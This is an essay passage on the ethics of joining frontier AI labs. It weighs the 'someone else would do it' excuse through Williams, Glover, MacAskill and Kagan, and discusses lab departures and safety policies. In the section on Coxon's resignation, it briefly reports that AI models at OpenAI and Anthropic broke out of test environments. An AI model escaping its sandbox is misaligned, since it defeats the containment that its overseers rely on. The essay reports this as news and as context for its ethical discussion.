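A new company speeds up research most when few others are in the field. In the earlier model, where each team working alone would take five years on average to make a discovery, a fourth team brings it forward by five months and an eleventh by about 17 days. This assumes that the new team brings its own people and chips rather than taking them from the others. On that reasoning, OpenAI's founding in 2015 probably mattered much more for speed than Ineffable Intelligence's did ten years later.

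The best evidence that these companies also spread safety practices is their policies on dangerous capabilities. In late summer 2023, Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before it trained or released more dangerous models. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework the following May. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's policy influenced both. The order of publication is consistent with that, but Britain had asked AI companies to publish safety policies before the summit it hosted in November 2023, so the others might have written something similar anyway.

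It is less clear that the policies restrain anyone. Anthropic originally said that if its models crossed certain thresholds, it would pause training until safeguards were in place. In February 2026 it said that parts of its earlier thinking had not worked, and it turned key commitments into public goals. This account comes from *Longitudinal review*, a page on a website hostile to Anthropic, but it is consistent with the company's statement to investors that it will not slow down alone.

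The new companies seem to have both sped up AI and spread safety policies, though the evidence that they sped it up is stronger. Rivals copied Anthropic's safety policy within months, but they also had to match its models, which cost them far more. A defender of Anthropic can reply that the race was already under way by 2021, so one more competitor added little speed and made the whole field somewhat more careful. That is plausible for Anthropic's first two years, but harder to maintain now that the company has $900 billion of commitments.

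### Respected recruits

Researchers like to work with good researchers, so a famous recruit can attract others. OpenAI's founders took this into account in their plans. In January 2016, Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense to be less open as AI got closer, but that sharing everything was right for the time being, at least “for recruitment purposes”.

Anthropic's founders similarly present its mission as a competitive advantage that attracts talented staff, according to Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek account of the share filing. Data from the investment firm SignalFire partly support this claim. In 2025 engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as to move the other way. Anthropic was hiring engineers 2.68 times as fast as it lost them, compared with 2.18 for OpenAI and 1.17 for Google, according to Mint's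 *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war*. Amodei said that some of his staff had turned down huge offers from Meta without talking to Mark Zuckerberg.

These figures do not separate the appeal of Anthropic's mission from that of a fast-growing startup with valuable shares. Michael Shamos, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Mint that the pattern was probably cyclical, because people want to work wherever the best model is. Anthropic kept 80 per cent of its early employees for two years, but DeepMind, which does not have the same reputation for caution, kept 78 per cent.

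Most of these moves were also between AI companies, so they added nobody to the field. Jacob Coxon, for example, left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. The recruits who affect the overall pace of AI are those who would otherwise have stayed out of the field.

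Suppose each recruit to AI draws in b outsiders on average, and each of those draws in b more. One recruit then adds 1 + b + b² + …, or 1/(1 − b) people, including the recruit. If b is 0.05, the total is about 1.05, so the effect on others is negligible. At the same value of b, a star who persuades ten outsiders to join adds about 11.5 people. Nobody has measured b for AI, and the sum ignores people who would otherwise have filled the recruits' jobs.

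### Worried experts and outside trust

Employing people who openly fear AI may make a lab look more trustworthy to governments and investors. If so, a worried researcher helps her employer even if her work never speeds up model development. 80,000 Hours had the impression that AI companies helped bring about the US government's 2023 executive order on safe AI. This suggests that officials listen to the labs, but not that worried employees are the reason.

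Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 was a rough test of the effect on investors. He said that the labs were “gambling with our lives”. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. If investors relied on safety staff for reassurance, this exchange should have alarmed them. Yet seven weeks later Anthropic filed to go public at an expected value of more than $1 trillion.

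In its IPO filing, Anthropic warned of “catastrophic or existential risks to humanity”. David Hsu of the Wharton business school told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Investors may see such candour as a sign of good management, or they may care mainly about revenue. Some sceptics think talk of danger makes the products seem more powerful. If so, worried experts would attract money by impressing investors rather than reassuring them.

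Coxon had a much larger effect on the public and on politicians. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders said the next day that he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Within days the heads of rival labs agreed it was time to slow down.

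Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes an almost unknown 27-year-old, one of hundreds of similar researchers in Silicon Valley. But he resigned a few weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their models had broken out of test environments. He sought advice from people in AI safety, and a network of nonprofits quickly amplified what he said. His letter might have gone unnoticed a year earlier. When another safety researcher left Anthropic earlier in 2026 to write poetry, warning that the world was in danger, there was no comparable response.

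### When belief in inevitability comes true

Altman's 2015 email shows how believing that AI is inevitable can help make it so. He concluded that nobody could stop AI, so he helped found a company that made it harder to stop. The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage* uses the term *manufactured inevitability* for a related pattern, in which people who call AI inevitable also use money and power to impose it. Its examples include Ohio State University, which required its students to use AI, and Purdue, which required AI competency for graduation. The essay also quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who in the 1970s called belief in inevitability a "powerful tranquilizer of the conscience".

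Whether the belief changes what labs do depends on how much a lab gains by racing while the other slows down. Suppose two labs each value a joint slowdown at 3, a joint race at 2, and slowing down alone at 0. If racing alone is worth 2.5, a lab does better to slow down only when it thinks the other is more than 80 per cent likely to do so too, so pessimism about the rival causes the race. If racing alone is worth 4, a lab does better to race whatever it expects, and persuading everyone that a slowdown is possible would change nothing. O'Callahan's description of the industry as a set of prisoners' dilemmas matches the second case. Lab leaders who say they would slow down if others did are describing the first, though they risk little by saying so.

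Drago doubts that a company would need to recruit engineers if it were sure the outcome was inevitable. He compares Mechanize's founders to Marx, who thought revolution was a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet to start one, and to Calvin, who preached to people whose fate he thought God had already decided.

But the founders may just be impatient. Besiroglu told the New York Times that Mechanize wanted full automation “as fast as possible”, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible'*. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to produce cures that could greatly extend the lives of people alive now, so the date matters enormously to those people. A founder may also want his own company to get the profits. The founders may not have adopted determinism in order to recruit, either. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, criticised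 their essay online, and a commenter there recalled that they had held similar views well before they started Mechanize.

So Drago has not shown that they are insincere. He has a stronger case that the argument affects recruits, who may feel less guilty about the work if they think it will happen anyway. No one has counted how many engineers took a job for this reason.

### Which people have these effects

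Founders have by far the largest effects, and most were already prominent. The Amodeis were vice-presidents at OpenAI, Dean was Google's chief scientist, and investors gave Sutskever billions largely because of his reputation. A prominent person who starts a lab should count the money, staff and competition it will attract among the effects of that choice, however good their intentions. A prominent researcher who joins an existing lab has a smaller effect of the same kind, mainly if they bring in people from outside the field.

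A junior engineer at a lab has almost none of this influence. She might persuade a friend to apply, but investors have not heard of her, and rivals will not change their plans because she was hired. She might found a company one day, but that is hardly a reason to refuse her first job, since she can think carefully about founding it when the time comes.

Leaving in public is the exception, because an unknown researcher can describe what colleagues say in private and people may believe him. Coxon probably influenced AI more by resigning than he would have by training models for several years. An engineer would be unwise to expect the same result, since most resignations get little attention. An engineer who leaves quietly gives up even that small chance of influence.

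## Whether "someone else will do it" excuses the person who does it

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies systems like ChatGPT, left Google in the spring of 2023 and said he regretted his life's work because of how people could misuse it. Fortune (2023) reported that he told the New York Times he consoled himself with “the normal excuse: If I hadn’t done it, somebody else would have”.

Philosophers usually distinguish an excuse from a justification. A person with a justification did nothing wrong, while a person with an excuse did something wrong but deserves less blame for it, for instance because somebody threatened or misled him. Nobody threatened or misled Hinton into studying neural networks, so if his remark clears him at all, it must be by justifying his work on the grounds that it added no harm, because the harm would have happened anyway.

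The remark may not be true of Hinton, who kept working on neural networks through years when most of his field had given up on them. Employers probably also fail to replace everything they lose when someone declines a job in AI. But suppose someone else really would do the same work. Ruth, the bank programmer with an offer from OpenAI, knows that if she declines, Omar will do the job just as well and just as quickly, and people from outside AI will fill any vacancy this leaves. She thinks the work is harmful. Does she do anything wrong by accepting?

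### George, Jim and integrity

The English philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a similar choice in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His poor health rules out many jobs. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but points out that the laboratory won't go away if George refuses. He wants George to take the post partly because he knows it would otherwise go to a man without George's scruples, who would probably push the research along faster.

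A utilitarian, who judges an act by its total effect on everyone's welfare, easily concludes that George should accept, because his family will be better off and the weapons will be developed more slowly. Williams thought many people would wonder whether this could be right. He traced the utilitarian's answer to an assumption he called negative responsibility. If only outcomes matter, George is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, so he has to answer for his rival's weapons as well as his own. Williams wanted to allow for the idea that “each of us is specially responsible for what he does”.

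In his other example, Jim is on a botanical expedition in South America and walks into a town square where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers as a warning to protesters. As a guest's privilege, the captain offers to free the others if Jim shoots one villager. If Jim declines, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The villagers beg Jim to accept. In a passage that MacAskill quotes, Williams supposed that the utilitarian is probably right about Jim. He disputed only that the answer is obvious. He also denied that Jim's refusal would make Pedro shoot, because Pedro has plans of his own, and he said the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative".

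Williams used "integrity" to mean more than honesty. People have commitments they take seriously, and their actions are their own partly because they come from those commitments. If George has to drop his opposition to weapons whenever somebody else's plans change which choice has the better consequences, what he does with his life depends on his rival's zeal rather than on his own opposition.

George is reluctant because he believes the work is wrong. A critic may call this squeamishness and say his discomfort is small beside the harm. Williams replied that this assumes what the critic needs to show, because it treats George's reluctance as one more unpleasant experience to add to the total. The critic has to argue with George's belief.

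Ruth can take some comfort from this. Williams gave George a worse rival and a family in trouble, both reasons to accept the job, so if George may still refuse, so may she. But the argument applies only to people who have the relevant convictions. O'Callahan, whose reasons for resigning were partly religious, has them. A colleague who has never minded working on AI gives up nothing of this kind by staying. Sincere convictions can also be bad, since a chemist might be just as deeply committed to building the weapons.

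### Glover's bandits

Jonathan Glover came close to the opposite conclusion in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (published in Polish translation as Glover, 2003). He too starts with a scientist who takes a job on chemical weapons because somebody else would. Glover noted that the same excuse would cover a hired killer or the supervisor of a gas chamber, since somebody else is always willing to do those jobs. Few people would accept the excuse in those cases, but anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find it hard to say what is wrong with it.

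The excuse that someone else will do it is hard to judge partly because people confuse it with other claims, such as the claim that one person's part is too small to matter. Glover thought this was often an illusion of scale. If you can save one person from starving, that life is worth no less because you can't save millions of others. Similarly, the 53 minutes by which an average researcher might speed up AI in a year seem tiny compared with the decades the whole field has taken, but we can't tell from that comparison whether they matter.

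Sometimes one person's share of a harm is imperceptible. Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each take one villager's lunch. A week later they plan another raid but have moral doubts. Each plate holds a hundred beans, and nobody would notice the loss of one, so this time each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. The villagers go as hungry as before, but the bandits leave “pleased to have done no harm”, as quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013). Glover concluded that if a hundred acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it, and the person who commits the act is answerable for that share.

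This is a good answer to someone who says that his share is too small, but it doesn't answer Ruth's excuse. To match her case, the example would need other bandits waiting to replace anyone who stayed at home, so that staying at home would save the villagers no beans.

Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, thought it didn't help to ask what would happen if everybody reasoned as Ruth does. We have to describe her act fully, as taking a job that someone equally good would otherwise take. If everyone in that position did the same, the outcome would be no worse than if they all stood aside for their replacements.

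Glover looked instead at the other consequences of taking the job. A scientist who declines a weapons post can look for more useful work, which his rival might not have done if he had missed out on the post. Refusing on principle may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues who respect him, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he accepts while disapproving, perhaps planning to work slowly, he has to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. He may also become disgusted with himself, and Glover thought people need some self-respect to behave well.

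These considerations apply even if Omar would write the same code as Ruth, because he would not replace the example she sets by refusing or the work she does elsewhere. They are modest, though. Glover accepted that a scientist whom nobody listens to, with a large family and hardly any chance of other work, might be right to take the weapons job, and that description fits George almost exactly. Someone with an offer from a frontier lab can usually find other work, so Glover's reasons will more often favour her declining, provided the other work is worth doing.

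### MacAskill's search for a victim

MacAskill more directly defends the person who takes the job, arguing that nobody has grounds to complain. If Sophie, the petrochemical engineer in his example, causes no more emissions than her replacement would, her donations make some people better off and nobody is worse off. He argues that the people most threatened by climate change would ask her to take the job if they knew the facts.

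A replacement rarely harms exactly the same people, however. A trader who speculates on wheat makes different trades from whoever would have had her job instead, so she harms some people who would otherwise have been safe. MacAskill defends her on the grounds that she foresees this harm but doesn't intend it, like a pilot who bombs a munitions factory to shorten a war, knowing that some civilians will die. This defence requires the good to be much larger than the harm. MacAskill does not think that one may cause the deaths of 100 civilians to save 101 others.

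Intention also helps explain why he excludes hit men, even though their victims might die anyway if the gang had another killer ready. Most people in AI intend no harm, so they pass this test. Someone who thinks mass unemployment would be the harm, and then joins Mechanize to help automate the economy, has a harder time passing it.

MacAskill's real-life examples are Oskar Schindler and Friedrich Engels. Schindler ran factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them inefficient, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Engels worked at a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to pay for Marx's research and printing. MacAskill thinks any moral objection to such jobs has to explain why we admire these two men. But both used their positions to achieve a great deal that a replacement would not have. An engineer who does the same work as a replacement would and keeps the salary isn't much like either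 of them.

He grants for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George. But he says integrity gives people no reason to refuse a job if their objection rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner who avoids an oil company because she wants lower emissions should think again if her refusal won't lower them. This is convincing if emissions are all she cares about. But George objects to making weapons himself, and he already knows someone else will make them if he doesn't.

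Other critics doubt the calculations. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog observes that people can feel wholly responsible for the good they do and only partly responsible for a harm they share with others. It quotes a Wall Street veteran named Allen, who thought that everyone involved in packaging mortgages into securities would have to give away more than they had ever made to undo the damage. MacAskill himself worried that donors might pick up the values of their rich colleagues, and suggested a public or even legally binding pledge. His organisation, 80,000 Hours, later advised readers to ask for details when someone defends their work by saying that another person would do it anyway.

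### When one departure in twenty ends a project

A related excuse is that a big lab can do without any one person, even if nobody replaces her. The philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011) describes the general problem. If enough people do something, the result is bad, yet what any one of them does seems to make no difference. He answers that at some point one more person must make the difference, and that each has some chance of being that person.

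Suppose that a lab cancels a project for every 20 people it loses. Nineteen departures change nothing, and one more ends a project. If Ruth worked there and had no idea how far the count had got, the chance that her departure would be the decisive one is 1 in 20. The expected effect of her leaving is therefore:

1/20 × 1 project = 0.05 of a project

This is also the average effect, because 20 departures together end one project. If the project would have brought advanced AI forward by ten days, her departure would delay advanced AI by an expected half a day, although 19 times out of 20 it would change nothing.

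The two figures match only if she is equally likely to be at any point in the count. Glover had already described a voter who knows how everyone else will vote, and so knows whether his own vote will change the result. An engineer who knows that three people have left, and expects nobody to follow her, can be sure that her departure won't end a project. If she knows that 19 have left, she can be sure that it will, which is 20 times the average effect.

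The philosopher Mark Budolfson argues that buffers can make the equality fail even for people who don't know the count. He writes about shoppers and supply chains, but his argument also applies to staff. Suppose the lab hires back to full strength every three months, loses five people in a typical quarter, and cancels a project only if 20 leave in the same quarter. If people leave independently, the chance that exactly 19 others leave in the same quarter as Ruth is about one in a million. In a reply to Kagan, Julia Nefsky doubts that every shared harm has a threshold. In the beans example, there may be no single bean whose loss any villager would notice, in which case nobody could take the decisive one.

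Budolfson is right that the expected effect can be far below the average. But a lab that fills a vacancy from its spare staff then has to hire someone to restore the buffer, so in the long run the buffer mostly passes the effect on to the labour market, where the net loss fraction applies. People also sometimes resign in waves rather than independently, as some AI researchers did in September 2026, which makes very bad quarters much more likely than the calculation assumes. The buffer is probably the better guide to the effect of one resignation over a few months, and the average is probably the better guide over several years.

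Kagan's argument has little force in Ruth's case if she is certain to be replaced. Suppose that 20 people, including her, could do the job and that OpenAI will offer it to each in turn. The post stays empty only if all 20 decline. If each of the other 19 is as likely to accept as to decline, the chance that Ruth's refusal will leave the post empty is about one in 524,000. If each has a 90 per cent chance of declining, the chance is about one in seven. The excuse therefore gets weaker as more people refuse.

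### An excuse that every candidate has

All 20 candidates can truthfully say that someone else would take the job. If that clears Ruth, it also clears Omar and the 18 others, so the harm happens and nobody has done anything wrong. Fanciullo's *The Psychological Basis of Collective Action* describes the same difficulty for group harms in general: if nobody has a reason to hold back, presumably nobody will, and the bad outcome follows. A consequentialist can accept this and say that the 20 should have agreed to refuse together, but that none of them could have prevented the harm alone.

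That is consistent, but it is hard to believe in other cases. If two men shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, each can truthfully say that his own shot made no difference. We would still call both murderers. Ruth's position is in one way worse than theirs, because she does the work, while Omar is only willing to do it.

People who find the excuse too convenient often appeal to complicity, which means knowingly taking part in a wrong that others carry out. A getaway driver is an accomplice to a robbery even if the gang had another driver waiting. On this view, Ruth's choice should be judged by what she joins, even if the lab could have managed without her. *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024), a guide to ethical research on large language models, uses a weaker notion, on which researchers who don't reflect on their design decisions are complicit in the avoidable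 consequences. Ruth can reply that she has reflected and concluded that she can't avoid the consequences, but that doesn't answer the comparison with the driver, who couldn't have prevented the robbery either.

We give people credit for their work even if someone else would have done it. Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and hardly anyone would say he didn't deserve it if they learned that someone else would have made the same discoveries. Someone who wants praise for work that others would have done can't easily use that fact to escape blame for it.

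Complicity has its own problems, though. Robbery is plainly wrong, but people disagree about whether building advanced AI is wrong at all, so the charge is strongest against those who believe it is. It is also unclear who counts as an accomplice. O'Callahan said that millions of people contribute to AI's acceleration, and if they are all accomplices, being one can't be very serious. Presumably someone who trains a frontier model contributes more than someone who sells the lab its office furniture, but nobody has a good rule for how much contribution makes a person complicit.

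### What researchers tell each other

Writers on the ethics of AI and mathematics have mostly tried to persuade their colleagues to stop using the excuse. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from a Stanford research centre, imagines a team that defends building a dubious model by saying that someone else will build it anyway, and probably build it worse. It replies that simply comparing the two outcomes leaves out integrity, and cites Williams. The citation slightly overstates his support, since Williams thought that integrity should count in the decision but supposed that Jim should probably shoot anyway.

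The same report also argues that when one company builds the most effective version of a dubious model, others consider similar research and lose ground if they don't pursue it. If so, the first company made a difference, and the excuse was false when the company used it. The argument is much weaker for Ruth, because her arrival adds no pressure if Omar's would have had the same effect. The Stanford authors concluded that the decision not to build is collective as well as individual, and noted that AI had no widely accepted equivalent of medicine's oaths and regulators.

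Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, gives two reasons why the argument fails. He says that moral behaviour is contagious, so others will imitate people who abstain from harmful research. This resembles Glover's point about colleagues, and it holds even if someone else does the work. But two of the three studies Hagendorff cites are about people who put solar panels on their roofs after others near them did, and a researcher who gives up a line of work makes a much larger sacrifice. His other reason is that breakthroughs aren't inevitable, so there is only some likelihood that others will make them.

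Maurice Chiodo, who has taught ethics to Cambridge mathematicians since 2016, makes the same correction from "will" to "might". In *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), he gives the example of Coxon, a Cambridge mathematics graduate who quit over what his employer was doing. Chiodo argues that few people have a mathematician's training, and that a new team may struggle to take over technical work if nobody from the old one will explain it. Even a delay can be enough, because a software flaw may be useful to an attacker for only a short time, and an organisation may change its leaders before it finds a replacement. Chiodo also warns that employers may offer more money to people who object, which suggests that those people are harder to replace than their employers claim.

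He also argues from logic that "if you don't do it, someone else will" is equivalent to "if no one else does it, you will", which he considers absurd. The equivalence holds for plain if-then statements, but the excuse is about what would happen in circumstances that haven't arisen, and such claims can't always be reversed this way. The fact that Omar would take a job if Ruth declined it doesn't mean that Ruth would take it if everyone else declined. Changing "will" to "might" is still good advice, because people who use the excuse are rarely certain that someone would replace them.

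Chiodo also discusses Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, in which 26 of 40 men obeyed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks of up to 450 volts. Milgram argued that people who obey come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible. The thought that "someone else will do it" may have a similar effect on a worried engineer. The experiment can't show this, because nobody told the volunteers that another person would press the switches if they refused.

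Chiodo started the course because he realised that nobody else would, which is the reverse of the excuse. He had tried to interest colleagues in a seminar series on ethics and got almost no response.

### Who pays for clean hands

Glover had a sharper complaint about people who refuse on principle. He named their principle after the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person takes no part in lies, even if lies come into the world and rule it without his help. Glover pointed out that when taking part would lead to a better outcome, someone who follows this principle keeps his hands clean but probably leaves others worse off.

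If George refuses, his children are worse off. His rival also develops weapons faster, so the people those weapons kill are worse off too. If Jim refuses, nineteen people die who could have lived, and they are begging him to shoot. It is hard to see what he could say about his integrity that they ought to accept. Glover said that if Jim simply couldn't bring himself to kill, we would see a splendid character trait that had too strong a hold on him. If Jim explained that he had read an article by Bernard Williams and must preserve his integrity, we would think much less of him. Glover compares such a person to a sinner in *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel is pulling her out of a lake of fire with an onion, the one thing she ever gave away, but she falls back because she kicks off the others who try to hold on to it.

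Glover thought that people are drawn to refusal partly because they confuse judging acts with judging characters. We can admire the kind of person who resigns and still think that he should have stayed. Glover also denied that we lose our moral identity by overruling a moral feeling. He might feel revulsion at experiments on animals, remember their benefits to medicine, and decide that his first reaction was excessive. An engineer might also decide on reflection that her unease about AI was excessive, though it might equally be the best evidence she has that the work is wrong.

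Lecture notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) describe a worry for Glover, that ordinary people who reasoned this way would rationalise all sorts of terrible behaviour, and his answer that a consequentialist could keep the idea secret. It is too late to keep it secret in AI, where O'Callahan's colleagues gave him the excuse as soon as he asked.

The charge about clean hands is strong against George and Jim, but it doesn't apply to Ruth. If Omar would do exactly what she would, Ruth is the only person worse off when she declines, because she gives up the salary.

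### What each view allows

Someone who thinks that only consequences count would disregard the direct harm of Ruth's work if someone else would certainly do it in her place, but would still weigh everything else. On this view, she may take the job if she would do enough good with the money, and she should decline it if she has something more useful to do. The answer is much the same for someone who asks only whether she makes anybody worse off, provided she doesn't intend the harm.

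If it is wrong to take part in a wrong, her excuse fails, although she may reasonably plead that her part is small. A person who believes, as Coxon did, that the labs are gambling with everyone's lives can't comfortably make that plea. On Williams's view, the answer depends on her convictions. Deep convictions against the work would give her a serious reason to refuse, and refusing would not be self-indulgent.

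Fairness gives Ruth another reason to hesitate. Lyons thought people should do their share in a joint effort even when it would succeed without them. Glover replied that this makes sense when eight people are pushing a car and one slacks off, because the rest have to push harder, but not when someone fails to vote. Lecture notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) object that unfairness may be bad even if it burdens nobody. In AI, unfairness could also burden others. If other engineers have given up good jobs to slow the field down, and Ruth takes one of those jobs, she profits from their sacrifice and helps make it useless.

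## Whether staying away leaves AI to less careful people

In the examples so far, Omar would have done the same work as Ruth in the same way. Suppose instead that he is just as skilled but worries much less about what AI might do. Ruth then has a better argument for taking the job. If people like her stay away, the labs will build the same systems with less careful staff, and everyone will be in more danger.

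The concern that staying away leaves AI to less careful people is a good reason for someone to join a lab only if whoever would otherwise get the job is less careful than she is. Her care must also affect what the lab does, and she has to stay careful through years of high pay, valuable shares and colleagues who believe in the company.

The first condition is doubtful for safety jobs. Most people who apply to do AI safety research already worry about AI. If Ruth turned down a post on Anthropic's alignment team, it would probably go to someone about as careful, perhaps from a nonprofit that would then be short of a researcher. The condition is more plausible for a job training larger models, since many people who could do that work have given the dangers little thought. But she would have fewer chances to be careful in that job, because her task would be to make the model more capable.

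### Rogero's objections and Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Several software engineers asked Joe Rogero, who writes about AI safety, whether they should work at a frontier lab. He always told them no. He thinks that an engineer who says "better me than the alternative" makes three assumptions:

1. She will do no better a job than the engineer who would replace her, so she won't advance AI capabilities any faster.
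2. Her work will make a real difference to safety.
3. Policy is hopeless, and she can't do more good outside the lab.

Rogero grants that the first may be true, but he wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on him not being too good at his job. He doubts the second because labs push their safety researchers towards work that helps the next product. He calls the third an unforced error, since many policymakers are privately worried and a crisis could change politics quickly.

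He also doubts that an insider could sound the alarm at the right moment. Labs share their most sensitive information only with senior staff, and a whistleblower usually gets only one chance. The danger may never appear as a single event that outsiders would recognise, so she might wait too long for better evidence.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, agrees with much of this and joined Anthropic anyway in November 2025, after almost seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His job was to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's model, Claude, should behave. He thinks there is a double-digit percent chance that this technology destroys humanity's future. He also thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not let any of them try, including Anthropic. In his view, the only viable justification for trying is that someone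 else might build it anyway.

He joined partly because, like 80,000 Hours, he thinks a responsible lab at the cutting edge can do some useful things better than outsiders can. He guesses that these benefits outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He adds that one person's work could do good even at a company that did harm overall. He also gives a strong objection to his own job, which is that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, however well written those instructions are.

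Rogero and Carlsmith largely agree about the danger, but they disagree about whether a careful company will use its position when doing so is expensive. Rogero thinks a lab that fell behind would lose its investors, so it could not afford to listen for long to alignment researchers who advised against training the next model. Carlsmith is also wary of any story in which Anthropic does the right thing even when that would cripple the company. He thinks it may someday need to drop out of the race alone, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

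Rogero's readers argued about the size of the stakes. One thought that raising a lab's chance of solving alignment from 20 to 20.01 per cent would be an incredible achievement for one person. Another replied that outside nonprofits might have an 80 per cent chance given enough time, and that this person's work at the lab would do net harm if it cut their chance by 0.0025 percentage points. These figures are right if the two efforts are independent and success by either would be enough. The lab's extra 0.01 points would help only in the 20 per cent of cases where the nonprofits fail, so they are worth 0.002 points. The nonprofits' loss of 0.0025 points would matter only in the 80 per cent of cases where the lab fails, which also comes to 0.002 points.

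But a nonprofit's research protects nobody unless the labs use it. A third reader made this point and asked who would apply the research if no alignment researchers worked at the labs. Rogero answered that ordinary engineers could follow a good manual. They probably could, if outsiders managed to write a complete one without access to the newest models.

### Shares, salaries and colleagues

One of Carlsmith's readers asked why he was comfortable taking Anthropic shares. If his work suggested that further training was unsafe, he could lose a lot of money by saying so.

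Carlsmith accepted that the conflict of interest was real. He planned to take the shares for now and to reconsider as he learned more about the job. He wanted the money partly to give away and partly for ordinary reasons, such as security, helping his family and perhaps raising children. He also thought that if only safety staff were expected to refuse shares, they would earn much less than the people who make models more powerful, and fewer good researchers would choose safety. A lab could avoid this by paying its safety staff the same amount in cash.

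Another Anthropic employee wrote that they hardly ever thought about the value of their shares when arguing inside the company for costly precautions. A reader answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed, but thought that friends at work and a secure, prestigious job were bigger sources of bias. This is plausible, and it means that giving up the shares would remove only part of the bias.

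According to an employee who had legally pledged half of their own shares, Anthropic adds three dollars for every dollar that its early staff donate, on up to half of their holdings. Someone who plans to give all their shares to charity therefore still has a strong reason to want a high share price, and may find it easier to act on that reason because it is generous.

### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

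In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, where they had led a team that worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by the summer of 2023. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get enough, and that safety had taken second place to “shiny products”. OpenAI then disbanded the team. That October Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, left, and OpenAI disbanded his team as well.

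These departures support the case for staying less than they first appear to. After careful people left, the company had fewer people working on its most serious risks, but Leike's team was already short of computing power while he was there to ask for it. He left because he had lost the argument, so his staying would probably have preserved less than his job title suggests.

Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and continued the same kind of research. If enough people make that move, careful staff should gather at one company. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, described something like this in the thread he posted when he resigned from Anthropic, which Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reproduces. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood it well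 but were “locked in a race to get there first”. He concluded that neither company was acting responsibly.

If he is right, a much more careful staff did not make the company behave very differently, which counts against the second condition. But he spent only four months at Anthropic. He also told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he worried about what the pressure would lead to later.

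Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI had a more definite result, making it easier for others to leave and speak out. He left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement never to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported the terms, OpenAI dropped them and told former staff that it would not take back their shares.

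### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman discussed this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Hirschman noticed that those who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses the people who would have complained most effectively. Nigeria's railways, for example, ran badly despite competition from lorries, partly because the customers who most needed good service had switched to lorries and stopped complaining. The fear that AI labs will end up with less careful staff is a version of Hirschman's argument.

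But a customer who switches to lorries no longer suffers from the trains, whereas a researcher who leaves a lab is still exposed to whatever it builds. Hirschman thought the real choice in such cases was whether to speak from inside or from outside. He also warned that people who stay to prevent the worst find it harder to leave as things deteriorate, because they feel more needed. A worried lab employee should be suspicious of a reason for staying that gets stronger as the lab behaves worse.

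Before resigning, Coxon, who worked on pretraining, shared his concerns with his bosses and considered moving to a safety role, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, but he decided that even safety work at Anthropic “felt like being complicit in the race”. He also consulted Kokotajlo, who told him quitting was right. He resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though, as Stanciuc pointed out, he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

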